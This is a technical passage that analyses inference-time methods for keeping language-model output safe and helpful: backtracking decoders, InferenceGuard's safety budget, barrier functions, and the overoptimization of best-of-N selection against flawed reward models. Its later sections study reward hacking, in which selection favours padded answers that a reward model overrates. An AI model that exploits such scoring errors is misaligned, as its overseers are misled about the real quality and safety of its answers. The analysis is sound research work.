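Errors can accumulate even when no single decision is badly wrong. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with three tokens, a, b and c, which the reference model writes equally often. The target is a random string without any c, so a correct decoder writes a and b half the time each. Suppose the value estimate is 10% too high whenever the last token is a. The decoder then writes a 52.4% of the time. The total variation distance from the target is about 0.19 for strings of 100 tokens, 0.55 for 1,000 tokens and 0.98 for 10,000 tokens, at which length the decoder almost never produces a typical string from the target.

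No string in this example breaks the rule against c, so only the mix of answers suffers. A late estimate is more dangerous for safety. In another of the paper's examples, the estimated value of a prefix is the correct value for the prefix one token earlier. The estimate is then the same for every candidate token, so the decoder follows the reference model. A cost estimator with this delay would react to "petrol" only after the next word, when a decoder that only moves forwards can no longer remove it.

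### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the decoder erase tokens. Their algorithm, VGB, treats all possible prefixes as a tree and wanders through it at random. Write W for the estimate of the exponential average in the exact next-token formula. At each step VGB stays put with probability one half, and otherwise it chooses between these moves:

- add token z, with weight p(z | prefix) · W(prefix, z)
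- erase the last token, with weight W(prefix)

If the estimates are exact, the weights for adding a token sum to W(prefix), so VGB is equally likely to add a token or go back. If they are inexact, going back lets later estimates change an earlier choice. For example, if a prefix has an estimate of 0.8 but every continuation has an estimate of 0.1, the weight for going back is 0.8 and the total weight for adding a token is 0.1, so when VGB moves, it goes back 89% of the time.

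Errors in the value estimates for partial responses cancel out over a long walk. If the estimate for a prefix is double what it should be, VGB gives double weight to extending the response into that prefix, but also double weight to backtracking out of it. In the long run, how often a finished response appears depends only on its own score. For a harm constraint, that score comes from the cost model, so backtracking corrects poor value estimates but not errors in the cost model.

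The guarantee requires an exact final score and estimates within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value at every prefix. For a response of H tokens, the number of steps needed to bring the output as close to the target as desired then grows with H² and (1 + ε)⁴. Many runs stop at an unfinished prefix, and repeating them brings the total to about H³, although a known modification reduces it to about H². Even H² is 40,000 steps for a 200-token answer, before constant factors, compared with 200 for an ordinary decoder.

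The condition on the estimates is also demanding. If a prefix has a 0.1% chance of a safe ending and the estimate is 10%, the estimate is off by less than ten percentage points but by a factor of 100. Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can succeed with a bound on the difference alone. They do prove a weaker guarantee for estimates that are accurate on average over the target's responses, but the number of steps then grows with H⁵.

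None of the VGB experiments concerned harm. On the a, b and c strings with a trained value function, VGB stayed closer to the target than forward-only decoding, and the gap grew as the strings got longer. In another experiment, a half-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for Python functions. The error in the distribution of test lengths was 70 with VGB and 92 without backtracking, while the distribution of test types and the share of distinct answers were about the same for both. To save time, the program in these experiments stopped as soon as it reached a complete response. The theorems assume a walk that continues until its starting point no longer matters, so they don't cover this faster version.

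## Search that tracks a remaining safety budget, and the claim of almost-sure safety

InferenceGuard, which Ji and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps a running total of harm, unlike the token-level decoders described so far. It treats the cost limit d as a budget, subtracts each token's cost from it, and gives a very low score to any response that uses up the whole budget. It can therefore reject a mildly risky phrase because earlier phrases have used up the budget, and accept the same phrase in a response that has been harmless until then.

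In the 2025 preprint, the team claims that the method makes responses safe "almost surely". The journal version, *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), limits the guarantee to safety as measured by the given cost model, and requires a large enough penalty for exceeding the safety budget. The experiments described below come from the preprint.

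### From a limit to a budget

Ji and colleagues describe text generation as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions under a limit. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action is the choice of the next token to append. The reward comes only when the response ends, but a safety cost can come at any token, so the program can detect harm early. The constraint in such a process usually limits the expected total cost.

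The usual solution uses a multiplier. Ji and colleagues avoid one because the standard algorithms need gradients from the language model, and because a hand-tuned multiplier makes it hard to get a high reward while keeping every response within the limit. The first objection doesn't apply to LARA, which calibrates its multiplier from samples alone.

Search that tracks a remaining safety budget adapts a method from general reinforcement learning. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget to the state and builds the constraint into the objective ("Sauté" is short for "safety augmented"). One motivating example is landing a plane, where being safe on average is not enough. Once the budget is part of the state, any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on the problem, and a single policy can serve several limits.

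Write z for the unspent budget. It starts at d, and after each token the program updates it:

new z = (z − cost of the token) / γ

The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later costs count for less. Ji and colleagues used d = 10 and γ = 0.999, so a cost at the 128th token counts about 12% less than the same cost at the first.

The table traces two four-token answers to the wasp-nest question, with invented costs, a budget of 5 and γ = 1.

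| Step | First answer | Cost | Budget left | Second answer | Cost | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 5 | | | 5 |
| 1 | Pour | 1 | 4 | Pour | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | hot | 1 | 3 | petrol | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | water | 0 | 3 | ? | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | inside | 1 | 2 | Never | 0 | −1 |

The first answer finishes with 2 points left in its safety budget and keeps its ordinary reward. The second exceeds its budget at "petrol", and no later token can restore it, even though the finished text is a warning against petrol.

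When z reaches zero or less, the program replaces the reward with a penalty of −n, where n is infinite in the theory and a large number in practice. The penalty is the same whether a response exceeds the budget by 0.1 or by 50, and cost has no effect on the score while some budget remains. For complete responses, this is equivalent to applying the constrained best-of-N filter to total cost. Tracking the budget also lets the program reject a response before it is finished.

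In a language model the state already includes the whole text, so a program could recompute z from it at any point. Storing z avoids recomputing it and lets a learned value function take it directly as an input. Tan, Dong and colleagues also add up risk over a response in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, to resist jailbreaks while rejecting fewer harmless requests.

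### The critic and the beam search

Ji and colleagues tried adding the safety budget to ARGS and to RE-Control, a method that adjusts the language model's internal state at each token, but this did not help. The penalty started only when the budget ran out, and by then a decoder that only moves forwards could not recover. InferenceGuard therefore predicts whether the budget will last, and it keeps many candidate texts so that it can drop the bad ones.

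The forecasts come from the critic, a network of about 0.7 billion parameters. Its inputs are z and the language model's hidden states, the vectors the model computes from the text. It has two outputs, or heads. One estimates the probability that some budget will remain at the end, and the other predicts the final reward. Ji and colleagues trained the critic on five sampled responses to each training prompt in PKU-SafeRLHF. Because the two heads learn separate targets, a developer can change the penalty n without retraining them.

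The search is a beam search, which extends several partial responses ("beams") in parallel. In the main experiments it worked as follows:

1. Extend the surviving partial responses by 32 tokens, sampling 128 continuations in all.
2. If the critic thinks a continuation is more likely than not to finish within budget, score it by its predicted reward. Otherwise give it the penalty. A finished response gets its actual reward if z is above zero, and the penalty if not.
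3. If every continuation gets the penalty, sample a new set. At each position, ban every token that appeared there in a failed continuation.
4. Keep the best quarter and repeat, up to a length of 128 tokens.

Another version omits the critic and applies the reward and cost models directly to the unfinished text.

The pseudocode allows two rounds of sampling per block, so step 3 happens at most once. If the second round fails too, the program keeps those continuations anyway. They all carry the same penalty, so the scores don't favor the least harmful ones.

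After 128 failed continuations, the ban in step 3 can remove most of the likely tokens at a position, including ordinary words such as "the". Ji and colleagues write that sampling in blocks keeps the text close to the reference model, but that argument doesn't apply to the retry. If the banned tokens hold 95% of the probability at each position, the ban alone adds log 20, or about 3.0, to the KL divergence per token, which comes to about 96 over one block. This may explain some odd English in the published examples. When asked how to attack a bank's computers, Alpaca-7B with InferenceGuard and its critic refused because "this type conversation might have dangerous implications towards reality".

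The critic also learned from responses that the reference model wrote on its own, so it predicts what would happen if the search stopped guiding the response, while the search needs to know what could happen if it continued. Alpaca-7B stays within budget only 29% of the time on its own. An accurate critic will therefore give many partial responses less than a 50% chance, even when further search could find a safe ending.

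### The almost-sure theorem

The safety theorem applies to the ideal version of the problem, in which running out of budget brings an infinite penalty. If a policy is optimal for that problem and its expected score is finite, it keeps the total cost within d with probability one.

The proof is short. If the policy overspent even once in a billion responses, its expected score would include one billionth of minus infinity, which is still minus infinity. The expected score is finite by assumption, so the probability of overspending must be zero.

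The proof is short because it assumes a finite expected score, which already implies most of the conclusion. With bounded rewards and an infinite penalty, a policy has a finite expected score exactly when it never exceeds the safety budget. Optimality matters only for the further claim that no other policy within the budget earns a higher reward.

The first condition for applying the theorem to a real system is that the costs are nonnegative. The total can then never fall, so a limit on the final total is the same as a limit after every token. Ji and colleagues call this assumption natural, reasoning that a safety violation normally incurs a penalty.

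The theorem also requires a policy with a finite expected score, which means that at least one possible response to the prompt fits the budget. This is easy to accept in principle, because the policy may write any string of tokens, including a plain refusal. But the actual search can return only what it samples, and it may never sample that refusal.

For the guarantee of almost-sure safety to apply, the system would have to run the optimal policy. The theorem describes that policy but doesn't bound the error of a program that approximates it with a learned critic and a limited number of samples. A developer can't infer from it how often InferenceGuard will exceed its safety budget, or how many beams would bring the failure rate below 1%.

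No program can use an infinite penalty, so Ji and colleagues prove that the best achievable value under a finite n approaches the ideal value as n grows. For text generation, a moderate penalty is enough. Appending a token has no random outcome, so an optimal policy can choose the single best response. Once n is somewhat larger than the range of possible rewards, any response within budget beats any response over it. A moderate penalty may not be enough for a robot in an unpredictable environment, because every policy with a high reward may carry some risk, and a finite penalty can make a small risk worth taking.

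Finally, "safe" in the theorem means only that the modelled cost stays within d, so the theorem does not rule out safety hacking.

A companion theorem justifies training the critic on hidden states instead of text. It assumes that the hidden states and the remaining budget determine the costs and what happens next. Under this assumption, there is an optimal policy that uses only this information. The theorem also requires the score to satisfy a continuity condition, which fails as written because the penalty applies when the remaining budget is exactly zero. Applying the penalty only below zero would fix this. Text with a length limit doesn't need the condition, since there are finitely many possible responses and so a best one must exist.

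### Negative costs and repeated charges

The assumption that costs are nonnegative does not fit the cost model in the experiments. Ji and colleagues used the *Safe RLHF* cost model, which Dai and colleagues trained to give safe responses scores below zero. The preprint lists average costs as low as −4.21 and does not mention raising negative scores to zero. It also plots the "maximum cumulative cost" of responses. If this is the peak of the running total, it can differ from the final total only when some costs are negative, so the search probably used the raw scores.

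Negative costs add to a response's remaining budget. Suppose d = 10 and γ = 1, and a response opens with 20 harmless tokens that cost −3 each, which raises the remaining budget to 70. The response can then include 12 harmful tokens that cost 5 each and still have 10 left, as much as it started with. This is the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues described, but within a single response. The total cost is still within the limit, so the theorem's conclusion holds, but the limit no longer controls how harmful any one passage can be. If the program used max(c, 0) for each token, as Peng and colleagues did for whole responses, the opening would add nothing to the budget and the second harmful token would exhaust it.

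The cost model rates all the text so far, not just the newest token. If InferenceGuard sums these ratings, as the preprint's description of a "token-wise" cost model suggests, it counts the same harmful phrase again at every later token. Whether a response stays within the budget then depends heavily on its length. With a budget of 10, a response whose prefixes all score 0.2 passes at 40 tokens, where the total is 8, and fails at 60, where it is 12. A full 128-token response can average only about 0.08 per prefix.

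The published numbers fit this reading. Alpaca-7B's responses have an average cost of 1.33, yet more than 70% of them exceed the budget of 10, which is easy to explain if the average refers to single ratings and the budget to their sum. Ji and colleagues also found that when they penalized costs in ARGS, it stayed within the limit by producing very short answers.

### Results on PKU-SafeRLHF

The experiments used two reference models with 7 billion parameters each. Alpaca-7B had no safety training, while Beaver-7B-v3 had gone through *Safe RLHF*. The table shows the share of responses within the budget of 10, and the average reward. "Price" means the search subtracted λ times the cost, with λ = 5, and "budget" means it used the tracked balance.

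| Method | Alpaca, within budget | Alpaca, reward | Beaver, within budget | Beaver, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 29.5% | 6.15 | 75.9% | 5.83 |
| Best-of-200, price | 54.2% | 5.25 | 85.8% | 6.61 |
| Best-of-200, budget | 60.1% | 7.51 | 97.8% | 9.01 |
| Beam search, price | 50.2% | 6.58 | 87.4% | 8.63 |
| Beam search, budget | 58.9% | 8.29 | 97.4% | 10.31 |
| ARGS, cost only | 81.6% | 0.19 | 98.4% | 0.01 |
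| InferenceGuard without critic | 88.1% | 7.08 | 99.7% | 10.26 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | 100% | 10.27 |

All the beam searches in the table, including InferenceGuard, used 128 beams. On Alpaca, InferenceGuard kept far more responses within budget than the other methods that also earned a reasonable reward. ARGS guided by the cost model alone came closest to InferenceGuard on safety, but its answers received very low reward scores. RE-Control, which the table omits, had almost no effect.

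Most of InferenceGuard's advantage on Alpaca seems to come from the retry with banned tokens. Replacing the cost penalty with a safety budget raised beam search from 50.2% to 58.9%. InferenceGuard without its critic reached 88.1%, and its listed settings differ from those of budget-aware beam search only in the retry. The retry's extra samples can't account for much of this jump, because doubling the beams to 256 brought budget-aware beam search only to 61.8%. The critic added about three points. Of InferenceGuard's components, the retry also moves the text furthest from what the reference model would normally write, and it isn't part of the theorem.

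The comparison with penalty-based search is less informative than it looks. Ji and colleagues set the penalty weight λ by hand instead of calibrating it to the limit. Raising λ from 5 to 10 increased the share of best-of-500 responses within budget on Alpaca only from 52.2% to 54.0%, while budget-aware best-of-500 reached 65.7%. This gap is strange, because a high enough penalty should select the draft with the lowest cost, and that draft is within budget whenever any draft is. The penalty may have applied to a different measure of harm from the running total used for the safety rate, such as the cost model's rating of the finished response.

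The average costs support the same conclusion. On Alpaca, price-based beam search had a lower average cost than InferenceGuard without its critic (−1.02 compared with −0.63), yet far fewer of its responses stayed within budget. Even if both methods had used the same measure, a lower average would not have guaranteed more responses within budget.

On Beaver, Ji and colleagues say that InferenceGuard earned the highest reward of the methods that produced no unsafe responses. Budget-aware beam search earned slightly more (10.31 against 10.27) but exceeded the budget on 2.6% of prompts. On Alpaca, beam search had a larger lead in reward (8.29 against 6.81). These averages include the responses that exceeded the budget, so they may make the less safe methods look better than they are. Comparing only the responses within budget would show more clearly how much the extra safety reduced helpfulness.

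The 100% result also does not rule out rare failures. Even if Ji and colleagues used all 3,400 test prompts in the dataset and saw no failure, the true failure rate on similar prompts could be as high as 0.09% at the 95% confidence level.

### Why 91% is compatible with the theorem

With the critic, InferenceGuard exceeded the safety budget on 8.96% of the Alpaca prompts. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to the optimal policy, because InferenceGuard is not optimal. It selects at most four times per response, from 128 continuations each time. If a block fails, it retries once, and if that fails too, it continues from the failed block. The critic may also discard an opening that had a good ending or keep one that had none.

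The program could abstain in these cases, because it has the final balance. As with constrained best-of-N, every generated response it returned would then be within the limit, for any number of beams and any critic.

The safety rates in the table are therefore best read as the share of prompts for which each search found an acceptable response. If each method abstained when it found none, InferenceGuard would withhold an answer on about 9% of the Alpaca prompts and budget-aware best-of-500 on 34%. InferenceGuard's advantage is that it can answer more often.

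The same cost model supplied the critic's training labels, guided the search and graded the results, so neither figure measures how often people would object to the responses. A dangerous response that this model rated as safe would pass the search and count as a success, and the experiments included no human ratings or separate safety model that could reveal the error. The reward model also guided the search and graded the results. Ji and colleagues left jailbreak prompts to future work.

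### Barrier functions: limiting each step

A budget restricts the total cost but lets a single token spend all of it. Control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other changing systems, has a tool that restricts each step instead. A control barrier function b assigns a positive number to states inside a safe set, zero to states on its boundary and a negative number to states outside. In a version for separate steps, the controller must ensure that

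b(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · b(current state)

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5 and a current value of 0.8, the next value must be at least 0.4, the one after that at least half of the new value, and so on. The system can approach the boundary but never cross it. A step from 0.8 to 0.1 would break the rule even though 0.1 is still on the safe side.

For a language model, the barrier can come from a text classifier, as in CBF-LLM, an early system of this kind. The decoder then accepts only tokens that meet the condition. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) note in *Barrier Steering* that earlier text-based work solved an optimization problem during decoding, which can slow generation considerably. Their method, BarrierSteer, works on hidden states. It learns a barrier from responses labelled safe or unsafe, then makes the smallest change to the hidden state that satisfies the condition.

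Suppose the language model is about to move its hidden state by v. BarrierSteer replaces v with the closest move u for which

∇b · u + α · b ≥ 0

where ∇b is the gradient of the barrier, the direction in which b rises fastest. If v already satisfies the condition, nothing changes. Otherwise, with a single barrier, the solution is

u = v − [(∇b · v + αb) / ‖∇b‖²] · ∇b

In a one-dimensional example with a barrier value of b = 0.8, α = 0.5 and a gradient of 1, a planned move of −0.7 becomes −0.4, so the barrier value falls to 0.4 instead of 0.1. A developer can train separate barriers for different harms and combine them with a smooth minimum, which is positive only if every barrier is positive.

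Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on four families of language models against ten kinds of attack, and report that it made the attacks succeed much less often. Its steering step was 58 to 79 times faster than that of SaP, the closest earlier method, because it computes the corrected hidden state with a formula instead of searching for it. BarrierSteer has no reward model, so it is designed to stay near the original response rather than to find the most helpful safe one.

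The guarantee holds only if the learned barrier captures the intended kind of safety. The training data make this difficult because every token of an unsafe response is labeled "unsafe", even a harmless greeting at the start. The formula also assumes that the barrier is nearly linear over one step, and it relies on a simplified account of how hidden states change.

*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* uses a more idealized model, in which the tokens' internal representations change continuously, and proves that controlling the first token alone is enough to turn a wide class of functions into barrier functions. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, use a similar model, where "time" is the passage of the text through the network's layers. They object that an ordinary barrier permits states arbitrarily close to the boundary, so a small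 error in the classifier or a small disturbance could make the output toxic.

Their remedy is a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that becomes infinite before the state reaches the boundary. If b is the distance from the toxicity threshold and ε is the required margin, one version is

V(b) = log [b / (b − ε)]

For a margin of 0.1, the penalty V is 0.41 at a distance of 0.3, 2.4 at 0.11, and infinite at 0.1. The controller limits how fast V may grow, which keeps the distance from falling below the starting distance or a chosen target distance, whichever is smaller. If the controller uses a smooth approximation of the real classifier, and the two never differ by more than η, the margin shrinks from ε to ε − η. For example, with a margin of 0.1 and an error of at most 0.04, the real classifier's score stays at least 0.06 below the threshold.

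The theorem assumes that the controller acts continuously, its corrections can be as large as necessary, and the state stays in a region where the first token can influence the last. Singh and colleagues tested the method on a toy transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle. Over 150 trials, the median closest approach to the threshold was 0.34 with the new controller and 0.08 with an ordinary barrier. No trial crossed the threshold, but 1.3% of the trials with the new controller came closer than the required margin, even without any disturbance. The likely cause is that the program updates its correction at intervals, while the proof assumes continuous updates. Singh and colleagues have not applied the controller to a pretrained language model, and they state that their guarantees describe the idealized model and its toxicity score.

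## How selection exploits errors in the reward model

A draft can have the highest score out of N because it is the best, or because the reward model overrates it. Drawing more drafts increases the chance of getting a very good one, but also the chance of getting one that is overrated. Suppose the reference model writes three kinds of answer to a prompt, and true quality runs from 0 to 10. The reward model scores two kinds correctly but gives a 10 to the third, a long, neatly formatted answer that never addresses the question.

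| Answer | Probability | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79% | 3 | 3 |
| Good | 20% | 5 | 5 |
| Padded | 1% | 10 | 0 |

Best-of-N returns a padded answer whenever at least one draft is padded, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N.

| N | Padded answer returned | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 10% | 5.3 | 4.3 |
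| 100 | 63% | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 99% | 10.0 | 0.03 |

Drawing more drafts mainly raises the chance of getting a good answer until there are about ten, after which it mainly raises the chance of getting a padded answer that the reward model overrates. This is overoptimization, which many papers call reward hacking. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who monitors only the score will think the answers are steadily improving.

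Random error alone doesn't produce this decline. Suppose that true quality and the reward model's error are independent and each follow a standard bell curve. The highest-scoring of 100 drafts then has an average score of about 3.5, half from quality and half from error. The score overstates the draft's quality, which economists call the winner's curse, but quality still rises with N. For quality to fall, the errors have to be worse among the highest scores, as they are with the padded answers.

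Similarly, *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) shows that hard selection works well when extreme scores are rare (a light tail) and that weaker selection is better when they are more common (a heavy tail). Its method adjusts the strength of selection to the tail. But scores alone are not enough to tell whether an outlier is good. An excellent answer could also score 10, as the padded one did, so a remedy needs either outside evidence of quality or an assumption about where the errors are.

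### How far best-of-N moves from the reference model

Let u be a response's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. In terms of u, the factor by which best-of-N multiplies a response's probability is N · u^(N−1). Since log u averages −1/N over the responses best-of-N returns, the limit is the same as for a single block in controlled decoding:

KL(best-of-N ‖ p) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

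The divergence equals the bound if no two drafts ever tie. Ties and repeated answers make the divergence smaller. In the wasp-nest example, best-of-20 had a divergence of 1.54, below the bound of 2.05.

For N = 128 the bound is 3.86 nats (the unit of divergence when logarithms are natural). For N = 500, the largest number of drafts in the best-of-N tests of Ji and colleagues, it is 5.22. Even divergences this small allow a complete change in behaviour. Moving all the probability onto 1% of the responses takes only log 100, or 4.6 nats. In the padded-answer example, best-of-500 returns a padded answer 99% of the time at a divergence of about 4.5. A low KL divergence is therefore weak protection against an error that affects one response in a hundred.

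### When a decline is inevitable

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) formally defines reward hacking for any selection method with a strength setting, such as N, where a higher setting raises both the average score and the KL divergence. Reward hacking occurs if, beyond some setting, average true quality is lower even though the score and divergence keep rising. The largest such setting is the hacking threshold, which is N = 10 in the example above. In the paper's illustration, true quality peaks in the upper part of the ranking and falls to zero at the top. Its average, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises from 0.19 with one draft to 0.68 with twelve, then falls to 0.22 with 128 and 0.06 with 500.

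Their main theorem is that as N increases, average true quality either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once. This allows four patterns: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement (which they call "reward grokking"), and steady decline. The word "inevitable" in the theorem's title therefore applies under a condition. If the highest-scoring responses are worse than those just below them, quality always declines once N is large enough.

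As stated, the theorem is too broad because it allows true quality to be any bounded function of rank. Suppose quality is 0 in the bottom half of the ranking, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. Average quality is then 0.49 with one draft, 0.93 with six, 0.06 with 500 and 0.99 with 50,000, so it changes direction twice. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with N. For best-of-N, the conclusion holds if true quality changes direction at most once along the ranking, which is plausible for many reward models but should be checked.

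### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues propose stopping at the threshold. Because N must be a whole number, they first introduce Best-of-Poisson, a selection method with finer control. It generates one draft plus a random number of others, and returns the highest-scoring one. The number of extra drafts follows a Poisson distribution whose mean, μ, can be any positive number. If scores are converted to ranks, the method needs at most about 0.007 nats more divergence than the tilted distribution with the same average score. It doesn't by itself protect against errors in the reward model, since it relies on the score just as the tilted distribution does.

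HedgeTune finds the setting. It needs a set of responses that have both a reward-model score and a true score, and it solves for the point where average true quality stops rising. Writing r*(u) for the true quality of responses at rank u, the condition for best-of-N is

∫ r*(u) · (1 + N log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1

In soft best-of-N with a fixed number of drafts, selecting harder improves true quality on average as long as the higher-scoring drafts in a pool still tend to be better, with each draft weighted by its chance of selection. At the threshold, the weighted covariance between rank and true quality within a pool averages zero.

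In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and reversed the reward model's ranking among the top-scoring summaries. When they reversed only the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-N did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-N when choosing from roughly 50 or more summaries.

The more realistic test used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, again from a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The "true" score came from an established reward model trained on human preferences, and the team trained much smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters, to imitate it. Hacking was worse when the small models had learned from fewer comparisons, or when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In those cases tuned soft best-of-N reached the peak true score and stayed near it as N grew. In some runs the true score fell from the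 second response onwards, so the best setting was no selection. Khalaf and colleagues later reported that tuning also helped on two harder question-answering benchmarks, with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters.

HedgeTune needs true scores, either from people or from a judge that is impractical to run on every draft, and it assumes that later prompts resemble the calibration prompts. It also uses one setting for every prompt, although the threshold may be 5 drafts on one prompt and 500 on another. It can only find the best stopping point, so in the padded-answer example it would stop at ten drafts and 10% of the answers would still be padded.

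### Coverage, and why more drafts eventually hurt

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) find that how well any selection method can do with an imperfect reward model depends on two numbers. They are a different team from the Huang and colleagues who derived the closed form for λ.

One quantity is e, the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the reference model's ordinary responses. In the example, the reward model is wrong by 10 points on 1% of responses, so e = √(0.01 × 10²) = 1. Although e is only one point on a ten-point scale, it comes entirely from rare 10-point errors.

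Coverage measures how likely the reference model is to write the answers that a better policy would give. We measure it with C, the ratio of an answer's probability under the better policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over answers drawn from the better policy. A large C means the reference model rarely writes the answers worth finding. For example, if the reference model writes good answers 20% of the time, and the better policy gives only those answers, in the same relative proportions, then C = 5.

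Huang and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, no method can guarantee to come closer to the better policy than e√C. If good answers are rare, the reward model's data say little about them, and no amount of computation makes up for that. For best-of-N, they bound the shortfall by roughly

R · C · log(R/e) / N + e√N

where R is the largest possible reward. The first term reflects the risk that no good draft turns up, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the cost of trusting the score. Best-of-N can make any response up to N times as likely, so it can multiply the mean squared error by up to N. With e = 1 and N = 100, that term is already 10, the whole length of the scale.

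Because N controls both terms, even the ideal N is a compromise. With that N, the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to e^(2/3), while the smallest shortfall theoretically possible shrinks in proportion to e. At e = 0.001, ignoring constants, these are 0.01 and 0.001. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot do better in general. However, a well-tuned N is close to optimal when the largest probability ratio is small, and not only the average.

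### Chi-squared pessimism

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two roles of N by penalizing a different divergence:

χ²(q ‖ p) = ½ · average of (q/p − 1)² over the reference model's responses

Moving all the probability onto 1% of the responses costs 4.6 under KL but 49.5 under chi-squared, so this penalty is far harsher on a policy that bets everything on rare answers. Maximizing the average reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence gives

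q(y | x) = p(y | x) · max(0, (r(x, y) − a) / β)

with a chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. The weight of a response grows in a straight line with its score, where the tilted distribution's weight grows exponentially.

With β = 0.5 in the padded-answer example, a is 2.97 and padded answers make up 14% of the output. Average true quality is 4.2, slightly below the peak of best-of-N, but it does not collapse as the number of drafts rises. With the tilted distribution, average true quality in this example never exceeds about 3.4 for any β, because an exponential weight strong enough to favour the good answers favours the padded ones far more.

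To sample from this distribution, the program draws N drafts and uses their scores to estimate a. It then goes through drafts in turn, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. In the example, this takes about 14 drafts on average. A larger N only makes the program less likely to run out of drafts before accepting one.

If β is about e/√C, the shortfall is within a constant factor of the e√C limit, so no method can do substantially better in the worst case. For a fixed β, the guarantee also holds for every N above a certain size. Quality can still fall as N grows, but not below the guaranteed level. However, β depends on e and C, which developers rarely know, so in practice they have to tune it against true scores. The method also assumes that the reward model is accurate on average for the given prompt.

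The experiments covered mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with reference models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with a single response from Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters).

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
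| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The method improved selection with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. The comparison favours the method, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but a fixed N for best-of-N. They say that many of the differences are not statistically significant. They suggest this is because the average and the largest probability ratio coincide when an answer is simply right or wrong, and best-of-N is already nearly optimal in that case.

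### Caution: a penalty for unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that the chi-squared penalty treats all unusual responses alike, including those that the reward model scores correctly. They adjust the score of each draft instead. The idea comes from "curiosity" in reinforcement learning, where a program seeks out situations that it predicts badly. Caution avoids them:

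1. Sample ordinary responses from the language model. No human labels are necessary.
2. Train a small predictor network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on those responses.
3. For each new draft, measure the predictor's error. A large error means the draft is unlike the training responses.
4. Subtract a multiple of that error from the reward, and return the draft with the highest result.

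The extra computation per draft is of the same order as scoring it with the reward model. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on GSM8K alone, then tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B with the 1.4-billion-parameter OASST reward model and up to N = 512 drafts. Each cell below gives the accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
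| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and beat best-of-N at its peak. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% comes from comparing caution at its best N with best-of-N at 512 drafts. With 512 drafts for both, the relative gain is 13.4%, which is still large. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty, a result that reflects how badly the reward model transfers to new tasks as much as it reflects the effect of caution.

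The predictor may partly be detecting formatting. In one case, the reward model gave the highest score among 1,000 drafts to a long, wrong solution that ignored the required answer format, and caution moved it to 996th place. A short, correct and properly formatted solution to another problem rose from 976th to first. The choice of features also matters. Training the predictor to imitate a random network instead of the reward model reduced accuracy at 512 drafts from 81.0% to 74.9% at the same penalty strength. Larger predictors did somewhat worse than small ones, apparently because they reproduced unfamiliar responses too well.

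The supporting theorem is less informative about overoptimization than the experiments are. It assumes linear rewards and normally distributed responses. In that setting, ordinary best-of-N also keeps improving as N grows, though more slowly than with caution, so there is no decline for caution to prevent.

Caution penalizes unfamiliar responses on the assumption that those are the ones the reward model misjudges. It would therefore miss a flaw in ordinary-looking text and lower the score of a rare but excellent answer. Missed flaws are the greater worry for safety. If the reference model often writes confident, dangerous advice, that advice is familiar to the predictor and gets no penalty. Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to safety tasks but have not tested this.

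### One score or two

HedgeTune, chi-squared pessimism and caution each correct a single score, but constrained decoding uses two. A developer could apply any of the three methods to the combined score r − λc, but that score's error includes λ times the cost model's error. If each model has a root-mean-square error of 1 and the errors are unrelated, the combined score at λ = 2 has an error of about 2.2. The methods' guarantees would also limit only the average loss in the combined score, which could come from unhelpful answers or harmful ones.

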